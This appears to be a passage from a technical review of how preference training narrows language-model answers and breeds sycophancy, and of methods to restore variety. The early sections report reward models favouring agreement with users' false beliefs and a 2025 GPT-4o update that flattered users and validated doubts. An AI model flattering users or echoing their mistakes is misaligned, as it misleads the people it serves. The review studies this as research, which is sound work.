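Suppose a user states a false belief, and the starting model agrees with it with probability p. Let m₁ be the average of exp(R/β) over the model's agreeing answers and m₀ the average over its correcting answers, where R is the evaluator's score. At the optimum of training, the probability of agreeing changes by

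p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z, where Z = p·m₁ + (1 − p)·m₀.

Agreement grows if m₁ > m₀ and shrinks if m₁ < m₀. The same formula applies to any feature that an answer either has or lacks, such as a list or the river metaphor.

When the KL penalty is strong, the condition depends mainly on which kind of answer has the higher average score, but when it is weak, a few very high scores can decide the outcome. Suppose the starting model agrees half the time and every agreeing answer scores 0.5. Of the correcting answers, 90% score 0.4 and 10% score 1.0, for an average of 0.46. At β = 1, agreement rises slightly, to 50.5%. At β = 0.1, it falls to about 6%, because the weaker penalty lets training strongly favor the corrections that score 1.0. A developer can therefore change whether training strengthens or weakens a habit by changing β alone.

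Shapira and colleagues trace the difference in average scores between agreeing and correcting answers to the preference data. Only pairs with one of each matter. If the reward model reproduces raters' choices exactly, agreeing answers score higher on average when the raters' log-odds of choosing them, averaged over these pairs, are positive.

A reward model can score correction higher on average even when most raters prefer agreement in most pairs. Suppose raters choose the agreeing answer 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, and 1% of the time in the tenth. The log-odds of choosing agreement are 0.41 and −4.60, and their weighted average is −0.09, so correction would get the higher average score.

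To measure how often reward models score agreeing answers above correcting ones, the researchers generated 64 answers of each kind for every prompt in a large set. Most of the prompts contained a user's mistaken belief or unfounded doubt. Three public reward models gave agreeing answers the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. The researchers used different instructions to produce the two kinds of answer, so some of the difference in scores may reflect tone instead of agreement.

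A language model then wrote several answers to each prompt, and the researchers kept the one that the reward model scored highest. On prompts where the reward model gave higher scores to agreement, choosing from more answers made the chosen one more likely to agree. On the other prompts, it made agreement less likely. The selection rule nearly guarantees this result, and no training took place. A released model trained with PPO was also more sycophantic than its SFT version, but that comparison did not vary the evaluator.

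The proposed correction subtracts a penalty, λ, from the score of any answer that agrees with a false belief:

λ = β·log(m₁ / m₀), or zero if m₁ is no larger than m₀.

If m₁ is twice m₀ and β = 0.1, the penalty is about 0.07. At the optimum, the penalty makes the trained model agree exactly as often as the starting model. Shapira and colleagues prove that this method changes the trained model less than any other way of preventing an increase in agreement. They did not test the method in training. A developer would also need a reliable detector of agreement, and a model under training could learn to exploit the detector's mistakes.

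### Emotional tone in summaries

Krasitskii, Gelbukh and colleagues (2026) report in *Why Summaries Turn Neutral* that preference optimization flattens the emotional tone of summaries. They trained Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B to summarise Reddit posts and news articles, and used a classifier to score the sentiment of each summary. They report that the variance of these scores was 30% to 40% lower after reinforcement learning than after supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Three people who compared 50 pairs of summaries also found those produced after reinforcement learning more neutral, rating them 2.1 on average, compared with 3.4 for SFT.

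The researchers mainly blame the KL penalty, but in theory a stronger penalty should preserve emotion, because it pulls the model back towards the SFT version, whose summaries were the most emotional. Instead, the variance fell from 0.210 after SFT to 0.184 at β = 0.05, 0.121 at β = 0.1 and 0.073 at β = 0.2. DPO showed the same trend. Some of the variance returned when the researchers relaxed the penalty on emotional words, which fits their explanation but does not resolve the conflict with the theory.

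They also misinterpret their main figure for the penalty's role, 82%. It is the share of the penalty's own effect that was negative, but they write that the penalty accounts for about 82% of the suppression of emotional words. The corresponding figures are 58% for the reward model and 75% for a step in PPO that limits the size of each update, so these percentages are not shares of one total. In a companion paper, *Multilingual Sentiment-Aware Text Summarization*, Krasitskii, Gelbukh and colleagues (2026) do divide up a total, attributing 62% to the penalty and 28% to the reward model.

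Neither paper changes the evaluator. The loss of emotion after SFT may come from a reward model that gives neutral wording higher scores. Testing this would require a second reward model, trained on labels that rank expressive summaries above equally accurate neutral ones.

### What developers have reported

Companies change their evaluators regularly and occasionally explain why a change went wrong. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o that the company released on April 25, 2025 and began withdrawing three days later. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. Among other changes, OpenAI had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

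Thumbs-up ratings usually come from the person who wrote the request. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that this makes raters favour agreement more, since people with a mistaken belief may reward answers that share it. The GPT-4o episode fits their conjecture but can't confirm it, because the update also changed how the model used memory and recent data. OpenAI says each change had looked beneficial on its own and that several may have contributed.

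OpenAI's tests before release had not revealed the problem. Its standard evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, although some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. In its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI acknowledged that one default personality could not suit every preference among 500 million weekly users.

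A case report can show that a habit appeared in a widely used product, and roughly when. Developers can also inspect reward signals and training data that outsiders never see. But to measure how much the evaluator contributed, a company would have to retrain the model with only the evaluator changed, and OpenAI does not report doing this for GPT-4o.

OpenAI's account of its models' habit of mentioning goblins is better evidence of a cause, because the company traced the habit to a particular reward signal. But OpenAI both removed that reward and filtered out training examples that mentioned the creatures, so if a later model stopped mentioning goblins, it would be unclear which step had worked. Mentions in GPT-5.4 Thinking dropped in March 2026, when the company withdrew the "Nerdy" personality that had prompted many of them. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, so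 the company used a written instruction to suppress the goblins in its coding tool, Codex.

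## Training methods that keep several good answers likely

OpenAI could withdraw the reward that had encouraged goblins because its staff had identified it. Most evaluator quirks are probably still undiscovered, so researchers have looked for training methods that keep several good answers likely without anyone finding the quirk first. Nearly all the tests so far used models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. They also measured variety within one model, so they are only indirect evidence of whether different companies' models would become less alike.

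### Adjusting the scores

Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation, a method from GX-Chen and colleagues, makes an even split among all the good answers the optimum of training. The developer sets a threshold τ, and answers that score below it keep their scores. Among the answers at or above τ, the algorithm takes the one that the reference model finds most probable, the anchor z. Every good answer y then gets the score

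R_new(y) = R(z) + β·log[π_ref(z) / π_ref(y)].

The evaluator's score for y no longer appears, so small quirks in the scores of good answers have no effect. The second term is a bonus for answers that the reference model rarely gives, and it exactly cancels the starting odds in the ratio rule.

Suppose people find the river, the thief and the weaver equally good as metaphors for time, but the evaluator scores them 1.00, 0.95 and 0.90. With τ = 0.8 and β = 0.1, the river is the anchor, and the optimum changes as follows:

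| Metaphor | Share before training | Original score | New score | Share with original scores | Share with new scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| River | 50% | 1.00 | 1.000 | 66% | 33% |
| Thief | 30% | 0.95 | 1.051 | 24% | 33% |
| Weaver | 20% | 0.90 | 1.092 | 10% | 33% |

The new scores give an even split at any β, because the bonus is proportional to β. If two companies' evaluators shared this quirk and both trained this way, their models would choose the same metaphor only a third of the time. However, the formula makes individual texts equally likely, not ideas. If the good answers included ten versions of the river metaphor and two of the weaver, the river would still come up five times as often.

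GX-Chen and colleagues tried the method on the task of outputting either 1 or 2, where ordinary training nearly always ended with a single answer. With the new method, many runs ended close to an even split and kept the correct format. The results are less clear for ordinary user requests, where the researchers set the threshold at an upper percentile of the scores in each batch. The better of two versions produced 4.62 distinct kinds of answer per prompt, compared with about four both before training and after training with two standard algorithms, but the difference could still be chance. Variety in meaning, measured by embeddings, was no higher than after standard training and was lower than before training. There was no sign that quality fell, as the answers scored 1.60 on a second reward model not used in training, compared with 1.28 to 1.32 for the standard algorithms.

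Inverse probability scaling, proposed by Sinha and colleagues, counteracts the feedback in which common answers receive more of the updates. The model writes a group of answers, and the algorithm divides each answer's reward by the share of the group that has the same outcome. If ten answers all score 1, and six use the river, three the thief and one the weaver, the reward becomes 1.67 for each river answer, 3.33 for each thief answer and 10 for the weaver answer. GRPO then subtracts the group's average of 3, so training makes the river less likely and the weaver much more likely.

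Without a KL penalty, this process settles where each outcome's probability is proportional to its reward. Scores of 1.00, 0.95 and 0.90 would give the three metaphors 35%, 33% and 32%. But bad answers that earn a little reward keep some probability too. If the model could also write fifty kinds of useless reply that each scored 0.1, those replies would make up 64% of its output. Sinha and colleagues warn that their method can preserve undesirable answers if the reward does not penalise them enough.

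The method also needs rewards with a meaningful zero. Adding ten points to every score makes no difference under the Bradley–Terry rule, but with this method it would make good and bad answers almost equally likely. The method therefore works better with automatic checks, which give wrong answers zero, than with a typical reward model.

Sinha and colleagues' main test used such checks. In HypoSpace, a set of puzzles with many valid solutions, the researchers know every solution and can count how many a model finds. Compared with ordinary GRPO, their method raised the share of solutions found from 16% to 44% on puzzles about causes, from 32% to 90% on reconstructing three-dimensional shapes, and from 10% to 61% on puzzles about logical rules in genetics. On the puzzles about causes, the share depended heavily on the settings and was only 18% with groups of four answers.

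Applying this to metaphors would require a program that recognises when two differently worded answers use the same image. If the algorithm treated every distinct text as its own outcome, all ten answers in a group would usually have the same frequency, and the scaling would have no effect.

Xiao and colleagues aim for the spread of raters' preferences, where standard training magnifies the majority's choice. Their method, preference matching, replaces the KL penalty with a reward for variety, so that training maximises

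J(π) = Σ π(y)·R(y) − Σ π(y)·log π(y).

The optimum is π(y) ∝ exp(R(y)). By the Bradley–Terry rule, the model's odds between two answers then equal the raters' odds. If 51% of raters prefer the river to the thief, the model writes about the river 51 times for every 49 times it writes about the thief. Training preserves a quirk in the reward model but doesn't magnify it.

A drawback is that worse answers also keep their share. If nine people in ten prefer a clear answer to a muddled one, the model still gives the muddled answer once for every nine clear ones. The formula also no longer includes the reference model, which favoured fluent text, so Xiao and colleagues apply the method only among answers that resemble natural language. They used KL divergence to measure how far the trained model was from the reward model's preferences. For Llama-2-7B, the divergence was 2.23 with standard training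 and 1.57 with this method. For OPT-1.3B, it was 1.16 and 0.68. Both models still fell well short of matching the reward model's preferences, which may themselves differ from people's.

### Choosing different training pairs

A developer can also leave the scores alone and change which answers go into the training pairs. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Preference Optimization*, do this for DPO, which usually learns from the highest- and lowest-scoring answers to each prompt. Their method, DivPO, has four steps:

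1. The model writes many answers to a prompt, and a reward model scores them.
2. Answers within a chosen percentage, ρ, of the top of the score range form a good group, and those within ρ of the bottom form a poor group.
3. The rarest answer in the good group becomes the preferred one, and the most common answer in the poor group becomes the rejected one.
4. Training continues with ordinary DPO on these pairs.

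Suppose the river, thief and weaver answers score 1.00, 0.95 and 0.90, and a garbled answer scores 0.2. The scores span 0.8, so with ρ = 25% the good group contains every answer within 0.2 of the top score, which includes all three. Ordinary DPO would use the river as the preferred answer, whereas DivPO uses the weaver if it is the rarest of the three. The developer can measure rarity by the model's own probabilities, by how often words recur, or by asking another language model.

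Lanchantin and colleagues first asked Llama 3.1 8B 10,000 times for a random person's first name, city of birth and occupation. More than 10% of the names were "Astrid". The training reward depended only on correct formatting, so no evaluator preferred one name to another. DPO with fresh answers at each step still reduced the average number of distinct values from about 1,100 to about 850. Their share of correctly formatted answers fell from 24% to 9%, which exaggerates the loss because training also more than doubled the number of correctly formatted answers. DivPO raised the average number of distinct values to about 5,400, and 99.8% of its answers were correctly formatted.

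In a second task, the model listed five words for a story with a given title. At ρ = 30%, DivPO's lists were 74.6% more varied than DPO's and scored 6.4% lower on the reward model. For the title "The Eyes of the World", "witness" appeared 11 times in 16 lists from the DPO model, while the DivPO model's most frequent word, "omniscient", appeared five times.

The advantage is much smaller for whole stories. The researchers gave each model's word lists to the original Llama model, which wrote 16 one-paragraph stories per title:

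| Source of the word lists | Distinct words | Reward-model score |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 766 | 0.1609 |
| DPO | 708 | 0.1638 |
| DivPO, ρ = 10% | 737 | 0.1625 |
| DivPO, ρ = 20% | 784 | 0.1603 |
| DivPO, ρ = 30% | 814 | 0.1600 |
| DivPO, ρ = 50% | 921 | 0.1528 |

With a setting somewhere between 10% and 20%, DivPO roughly matches the original model's variety and score, so it recovers the variety DPO lost mainly by giving up DPO's gain in score. At 30% it does a little better, using 6% more distinct words than the original model and scoring only 0.6% lower. The same reward model chose the training pairs and graded the results, so people might judge the loss in quality differently.

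### Roles and tags

DivPO permanently makes the model's answers more varied, even for users who want only its best answer. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) makes variety optional by adding a numbered role to the instructions, such as "You are role 3." During training, six roles answer each request. An answer earns a reward for differing from the nearest of the other five, but only if a reward model scores it above a threshold. The threshold starts at the lowest score among five answers by the original model and rises by a set fraction of the gap between their average and highest scores. Training also penalizes excessive length, switching languages and formatting faults. The trained model answers in its standard way when the instructions don't include a role.

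Asked 100 times to name a shade of blue, the trained Qwen3-8B gave 40 different shades, compared with 18 before training. On open-ended requests kept out of training, the average embedding distance between its answers rose from 0.13 to 0.48, while DivPO reached 0.27. The average score on seven tests of general ability also rose, from 62.9% to 73.2%. But the model took those tests without roles, so they don't measure the quality of its varied answers. NoveltyBench, a set of prompts with many acceptable answers, does give the varied answers a quality score:

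| Starting model | Distance before | Distance after | Quality before | Quality after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.22 | 0.47 | 4.58 | 5.47 |
| Qwen3-8B with step-by-step reasoning | 0.26 | 0.80 | 4.90 | 3.39 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.31 | 0.39 | 4.80 | 6.17 |
| GLM-4-9B | 0.41 | 0.52 | 4.14 | 2.70 |

Quality rose in two cases and fell sharply in the other two. A distance of 0.80 means a similarity of 0.20, about what Jiang and colleagues reported for random pairs of answers, though scores from different encoders are only roughly comparable. Answers that all address the same prompt should rarely be that far apart.

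An example in the paper shows that useful variety can be hard to tell from error. The prompt asked for a well-received book that often appears in lists of top books. Six samples from the original model all named *To Kill a Mockingbird*. The six roles each gave a different book, including *The Great Gatsby*. But four of the six titles contained "Night" or "Midnight", and one of those, *The Night Fire*, is a recent crime novel that few such lists would include.

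The threshold evidently matters. Rewarding only variety made the answers even more varied, but the model's accuracy collapsed when it answered in its roles. Adding a variety score to the quality score also worked poorly, because a small weight on variety had only a modest effect and larger weights reduced accuracy.

These methods all change the training stage that uses an evaluator, but in several open models most of the variety disappeared earlier, during supervised fine-tuning (SFT). *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (Springer, Advani and colleagues, 2026) addresses that earlier loss. It reports that in the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, larger base models told more varied stories than smaller ones, but the opposite was true after instruction training. Larger models may fit the narrow range of the training examples more closely.

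In their remedy, a language model labels each pretraining passage with tags for its topic, location, characters and so on, and the new model learns to write the tags before the text. During SFT, tags also come before each example answer, but the model learns only from the answer, not from the choice of tags. SFT can then teach it how to write about a subject with little effect on which subjects it chooses. When someone asks for a story, the model writes tags and then a story to match, and the user sees only the story.

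The researchers measured variety in stories as entropy, averaged over features such as location, genre and the main character's name. For a model with 2.5 billion parameters, entropy was 8.56 in the base model, 6.88 after ordinary SFT and 8.30 with tags, so the tags recovered about 85% of the entropy lost in ordinary SFT. Average accuracy on nine standard tests was 62.3% with tags and 62.4% with ordinary SFT. The main drawback is that the method depends on tagged pretraining. When the researchers introduced tags only at the SFT stage, most of the benefit disappeared, so a company can't simply apply the method to a model it already has. They also didn't train the model beyond SFT, and an evaluator used in a later stage could still teach it to prefer certain tags.

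Two other methods start from finished models. *CreativeInstruct* (Sahu, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin, 2026) uses SFT to teach a model to insert marked passages in which it writes more freely, as a base model would. Raters found the trained model's stories more creative than the original assistant's in 70.3% of cases. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) first continues pretraining on creative writing, then uses reinforcement learning that rewards variety across a group of stories. The paper reports large gains in variety without losing quality.

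### Models that vary too much

A model's answers can be too varied. Skobelev and colleagues compare a model with the people it should resemble by calculating how often two independent answers match. If people choose three answers 50%, 30% and 20% of the time, the chance of a match is 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.38. If a model chooses them 92%, 7% and 1% of the time, the chance is 0.85. Dividing the model's figure by the people's gives 2.2, which means that the model has fewer than half as many effective choices as people do. A ratio below 1 means that the model varies more than people do.

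On programming problems, the researchers compared the variety of four small models' solutions with that of human solutions that had passed an automatic check. They measured variety by the similarity of the programs' structure instead of by exact matches. Two Qwen models were more varied than the human programmers and two Gemma models were less varied, with typical ratios of model to human variety from 0.74 to 1.64. After SFT on human solutions, all four models' ratios moved closer to 1. A method that rewards variety regardless of the starting point would have pushed the Qwen models further from the human level.

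The same four models also answered questions from three large opinion surveys, each time as someone from a particular demographic group. Three of the models began with typical ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. After SFT on more than about 3,000 human answers, all four were within 10% of the human level on every survey. SFT on small datasets could move a model further from the human level. The model that had started closest to it rose to a ratio of 2.2 on one survey before it recovered.

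These results show that SFT doesn't have to narrow a model if its examples are varied and numerous enough. They are weaker evidence about creative requests, for which developers rarely have thousands of human answers. The ratio also doesn't measure which answers are common. A model that reversed the 50–30–20 split to 20–30–50 would have a perfect ratio of 1 while misrepresenting what people think.

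### What kind of variety opinions need

Almost any spread over good metaphors will do, but for opinions the developer has to decide what the variety is for. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) sets out three aims: Overton, steerable and distributional pluralism. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) illustrates them with the example of whether a city should expand its car-free streets. In its invented population, 50% want a broad expansion, 30% want one with exemptions and 20% want to keep current car access.

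Under Overton pluralism, one reply would set out all three positions. Under steerable pluralism, the reply would reason consistently from a view the user chose, such as prioritizing people with limited mobility. Under distributional pluralism, the model would argue for a broad expansion in half its replies.

Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation would serve none of these aims if each position were a separate reply, because it would give each position a third of the replies. That over-represents the smallest group and still shows each user only one view. Preference matching comes closer to the distributional aim, but it copies how often raters prefer one reply to another, and people may prefer a well-argued reply they disagree with. SFT on survey answers targets that aim more directly. Sorensen and colleagues recommend the distributional aim mainly for simulating or studying a population. A person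 asking an assistant about car-free streets has little use for a randomly chosen voter's view.

A model that matches a whole population's views can also be badly wrong about groups within it. Wu and Bodhwani give an example with two equal-sized groups, one favouring option A by 80% to 20% and the other favouring option B by the same margin. A model that swapped the groups' views would still match the overall 50–50 split. Wu and Bodhwani also point out that a narrow set of answers is correct when a population largely agrees.

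Overton pluralism suits ordinary users better. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trains a single small model to present several perspectives, whereas earlier systems combined the output of several models, each representing a community. Of the 29 papers Wu and Bodhwani found that pursued one of the three aims and compared the results with data from real people, only four addressed the Overton aim. A model that always gave the same balanced reply would look very repetitive on an embedding test, even if it included every important view.

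### Evaluators with more than one taste

A standard reward model gives each answer one score, which hides any disagreement among raters. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) divides the alternatives into two families. One predicts a spread of ratings for each answer, and the other uses information about the raters to learn separate preferences for groups or individuals.

The simplest spread has an average, μ, and a standard deviation, s. If ratings follow bell curves, the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is

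P(A preferred to B) = Φ[(μ_A − μ_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²)],

where Φ converts the result into a probability. Comparisons alone can't fully determine these numbers. Averages of 1 and 0 with standard deviations of 1 predict that 76% of raters prefer A, and so do averages of 2 and 0 with standard deviations of 2. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling* resolves this by adding coarse quality labels, which fix the scale.

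A bell curve has only one peak, so it poorly describes raters who fall into two camps. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) presents a reward model whose score distribution can have several peaks. To illustrate this, the researchers drew 100 scores for one answer from three reward models. Their model's scores formed several separate clusters, a language-model judge's scores formed a single peak, and a conventional reward model gave the same score every time. The example shows that their model can represent disagreement, but not that the clusters match real groups of people.

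*Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) uses a method for modelling individuals. The reward model learns a small number of shared components, and each rater gets a set of weights on them:

R_n(y) = w_n1·V_1(y) + w_n2·V_2(y) + …

Here V_1 and V_2 are the components' scores for an answer, and w_n1 and w_n2 are the weights of rater n. Suppose the first component scores the river 1 and the thief 0, and the second does the reverse. A rater with weights of 0.8 and 0.2 prefers the river by 0.6, and one with weights of 0.3 and 0.7 prefers the thief by 0.4. Raters share the same components, so the developer needs few ratings to add a new person.

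Such an evaluator preserves variety only if training keeps the raters' scores separate. The two raters' average score favours the river by 0.1, and at β = 0.01 the ratio rule would turn that gap into odds of about 22,000 to 1. In *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, a jury of modelled raters votes on the answers instead. But voting also produces a single winner, so a jury that always split 60–40 would always choose the majority's answer. The paper notes that no voting rule can have every desirable property.

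Personal reward models are fitted to each user's preferences, so users don't have to share one best answer. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) lists them among the methods for steerable pluralism, along with Group Preference Optimization, which adapts a model to a group from a few examples. Different users could then receive different answers, even if each user always received the same one. This would work well for metaphors, but on matters of opinion the model could simply agree with each user, which many evaluators already reward. Sorensen and colleagues add that if developers define groups too broadly, the model may reproduce stereotypes instead of group members' actual views.

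### Who decides which answers are good enough

Most of these methods need to separate legitimate variety from error, and they usually rely on the evaluator whose quirks caused the concern to do it. In the example with three metaphors, all three passed a threshold of 0.8. At 0.92, the weaver would fail because of the quirk that the method should neutralise. It would keep its original score of 0.90, and its share would be 7% of answers at β = 0.1 and about one in 100,000 at β = 0.01. The method removes the effect of quirks among passing answers, but they still have their full effect between passing and failing answers.

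If a relative threshold is set at an upper percentile of each batch, some answers always fail, even when all are good, and some always pass, even when all are bad. DivPO's poor group likewise always contains at least one answer, so training discourages one even when all are good. The threshold in *Forty Shades of Blue* depends on the original model's scores, so all six answers can pass, but it still relies on a reward model to produce those scores.

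The audits give reason to worry about which answers would fall below the threshold. Evaluators that let attractive formatting outweigh quality might reject a plain but better answer. A left-leaning reward model, like those that Fulay and colleagues tested, could exclude right-leaning replies more often than left-leaning ones, and training would then spread probability evenly over the remaining replies. The model's replies would look varied even though most came from one side. If several companies set their thresholds with related reward models, their models could all lack the same answers.

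A poll could replace a reward model in deciding which opinions are reasonable. Sorensen and colleagues suggest counting a view as reasonable if enough of the people polled support it. They also accept views for which there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence. These criteria make the choice of acceptable views visible, but someone still has to set the required level of support, and a popular view can be false. To limit false balance, they propose that models also indicate how much support each view has, which they note current models do poorly.

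For creative requests, developers could check the threshold against human ratings. They could take the answers that people rated about as highly as the best one for each request, count how many the threshold rejects, and see whether the rejected answers share a style. The ratings that Jiang and colleagues gathered would be enough for a first test. If the rejected answers do share a style, lowering the threshold would accept more of them, but also more of the answers that people rated as poor.

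## Prompting and sampling for variety

Most users can't retrain a model, but they can change what they ask for. Developers who use a model through a programming interface can usually also change the settings that control how it samples words. Both changes are easy to make, and neither alters the evaluator or what the model learned from it.

### Raising the temperature

Temperature, T, is the usual setting for controlling randomness. The program divides the log-odds between any two possible next tokens by T before it draws one, so a T above 1 moves the odds closer to even. How much variety this adds depends on how lopsided the odds were.

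Slides for *SimpleStrat*, a prompting method, describe a model that answered "rock" 99 times out of 100 when asked to play rock, paper, scissors. If there were only one other answer, with a probability of 1%, the log-odds would be ln 99, or about 4.6. A temperature of 2 would halve them to 2.3, and the other answer would come up 9% of the time. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* measured log-odds of 14 in GPT-4o on some prompts. With a gap that large, the other answer would appear about once in 1,100 draws at a temperature of 2. The paper calculates that a 70–30 split would need a temperature near 17, but the interface allows at most 2.

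A real model also has thousands of unsuitable tokens to choose from. Suppose its favourite word has a probability of 98%, a second good word has 1%, and 1,000 nonsensical tokens share the last 1%:

| Temperature | Favourite | Second good word | Nonsense |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 1% | 1% |
| 1.5 | 66% | 3% | 31% |
| 2 | 23% | 2% | 74% |

The second good word hardly gains, because the nonsensical tokens are so numerous that together they take most of the probability the favourite loses.

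Other sampling rules remove unlikely tokens. Min-p, which Jiang and colleagues tried, keeps only tokens whose probability is at least a set fraction of the most likely token's. A fraction of 0.1 would remove the nonsense but also the second good word. Lowering the fraction to 0.005 would keep both good words, and a high temperature could then make their probabilities more equal. This works only if good words are more probable than bad ones.

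### Good words far down the ranking

In *Sampling More, Getting Less*, Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined where good next tokens fall in a model's ranking. They took unfinished answers, tried next tokens from all over the ranking, and let the model complete each version. A judge model then decided which completions were acceptable. In a story task with Qwen3.5-35B, good tokens appeared far down the ranking, mixed with bad ones, so any cut-off would either exclude good tokens or admit bad ones.

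To estimate how much variety was lost, the researchers had a sampler use the judge's verdicts for the first two tokens of an answer. The sampler's variety score was 0.40, compared with 0.29 for the best min-p setting and 0.25 with no filter. The scores had wide margins of error, but the sampler also used the verdicts for only a very small part of each answer.

The other obstacle is that models concentrate probability on a few good words even when all the good words should be equally likely. When asked for a random city, GPT-5.5 repeatedly answered "Valparaíso, Chile". Banayeeanzade and colleagues prove that if almost every output has to be acceptable, adjusting temperature alone preserves at most about half of the possible variety at each point where the text could branch. After ten such points, at most about a thousandth remains. The proof assumes that when words are ranked by probability,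 each is less likely than the one before it by the same factor, which is only approximately true.

These results explain why changing the sampling rule recovers so little variety. They don't apply to changing the prompt, which changes the model's probabilities.

### Describing a distribution without sampling from it

*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* asked GPT-4o for a random whole number from 1 to 100, and the model returned 42 in 78% of calls. When told not to pick 42, it returned 37 in 52% of calls. The paper then gave the model target distributions, such as 70% A and 30% B, and measured error as the share of probability that would have to move to match each target. Eight prompts that asked for one draw per call had average errors of 0.43 or more. Asking for a list of examples or for the probabilities reduced the error to 0.03.

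The model could describe the distribution easily in that test because it had just read it, so a test on 100 opinion questions from Pew surveys is more informative. GPT-4o first answered each question as 100 different people, whose age, party and other traits the prompt described. Its error against the real survey was 0.46. Over 50 repeated calls, it gave the same answer every time for 57% of the combinations of person and question. The error was only 0.22 when a single call asked GPT-4o how the population would answer. GPT-4o may have read some of the published results during training, but that would not explain why it did so much worse when it answered as individuals.

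### Asking for several answers at once

Zhang and colleagues propose Verbalized Sampling, which moves the random choice of an answer outside the model. The prompt asks for, say, five answers, each with a probability. A person or program then picks one at random, either weighted by the stated probabilities or with equal chances. The prompt can also ask for only unlikely answers, such as those with probabilities below 10%.

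On this account, typicality bias makes a model most likely to answer a request for a joke with the most familiar one. When asked for a distribution of jokes, it is most likely to reply with a list of several. In one check, Claude 4 Sonnet gave probabilities for the names of US states, and their averages over ten attempts closely matched how often the names appear in a large collection of pretraining text.

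On poems, stories and jokes, the method made answers 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied as asking for one answer at a time, by embedding distance. Raters also scored pairs of answers from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar):

| Task | One answer at a time | Plain list | List with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

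For jokes, a plain list produced nearly all of the gain in variety. For poems and stories, most of the gain appeared only when the model also gave probabilities. Larger models gained 1.5 to 2 times as much variety as smaller ones. The basic version of the method lowered quality somewhat, mainly in smaller models.

The gains on other tasks were more mixed:

- **Simulated conversations.** Models played people whom someone was asking to donate to charity. The amounts they gave came closer to those of real participants, but their language remained more complex than people's.
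- **Questions with many right answers.** On 40 questions such as "Name a US state", the method covered more of the right answers, and nearly all its answers were still correct.
- **Practice problems.** Small models trained on 1,000 generated mathematics problems averaged 36.1% on three tests when the problems came from Verbalized Sampling, 34.3% when they came from plain lists and 30.6% when the generating model wrote one at a time. Without this training they averaged 32.8%.

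A later comparison found little benefit from asking for probabilities. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) mainly studies how to pick the most suitable model for each request, but it also compares prompts. It adds up the quality scores of the distinct answers and divides by the highest possible total. After 200 answers to open-ended requests, GPT-4o scored 24.8% when asked for every answer it could think of, and 19.6% when also asked for probabilities. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model's score fell from 26.1% to 23.8%. With the instructions in a system message, as in the original method, asking for probabilities raised the scores by one point or less.

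Zhang and colleagues usually asked for five answers, while Liu and colleagues asked for as many as possible. Asking for a list helped in both studies, so it is probably the more dependable part of the method.

Answers given in a list get lower quality scores. When each request went to a randomly chosen model, asking for all answers instead of one at a time raised the number of distinct answers among 50 from 13.7 to 27.8, but the average quality score from a Skywork reward model fell from 4.9 to 3.7 out of 10. Answers later in a list tended to score worse. Listed answers were also much shorter, so part of the drop may reflect the reward model's preferences about length.

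Liu and colleagues collected 50 answers to each of ten requests, using lists from either one random model or all 18 models in their pool. On average, 35.9 of the answers were distinct with one model and 36.6 with 18. If the models' lists had started with different ideas, pooling them should have helped much more. The sample is small, and all 18 models came from four families, but the result suggests that a user gains little variety from asking several models for short lists instead of one model for a long one.

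### Five ways to ask for a better metaphor

A prompt can also ask for originality without asking for a list. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* tested this by comparing its plain request for a metaphor, about time or one of 11 other topics, with five rewordings. It used the same 15 models, with 50 answers per model to each version. The rewordings:

- asked for a "creative" metaphor;
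- asked for an original and memorable one that avoids clichés;
- asked for inspiration from an unexpected domain;
- told the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery;
- told the model to consider what most language models would write and then do something else.

Every rewording increased variety within the models and in the pooled answers, and the poet version usually did so most. In the pooled answers, it raised the average embedding distance from 0.341 to 0.443, or by 30%. Another measure, effective rank, rose by 175%, from 43.7 to 120.2. It is roughly the number of independent directions in which the answers differ:

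effective rank = exp(−Σ p_i·log p_i),

where p_i is the share of the total variation that lies in direction i. Two directions with equal shares give an effective rank of 2, however small the differences between answers are. By this measure, time was one of the most varied topics under the plain prompt, although models repeated themselves on it more than on any other by average distance. The 30% rise is therefore the better guide to how much the answers changed.

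The rewordings had a less clear effect on the variety of ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues had Claude Fable 5 sort answers by idea for the plain prompt and two of the rewordings. The most common idea's share fell from 48% of the classifiable answers to 34% with the poet prompt and 35% with the instruction to avoid the usual choice. But the effective number of ideas rose from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be due to chance. The share of answers that fitted none of the main ideas rose from 20% to about 40%. Those answers could be fresh metaphors or muddled ones, and the researchers did not measure quality.

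Each model's answers became more varied, but the distance between the models' average answers fell by 3% to 12% under four of the five rewordings. Effective rank rose in the same comparison, so the averages differed in more directions without being further apart overall. A prompt can evidently make each model's answers more varied while doing little to make the models less alike.

### Whether training destroys variety or hides it

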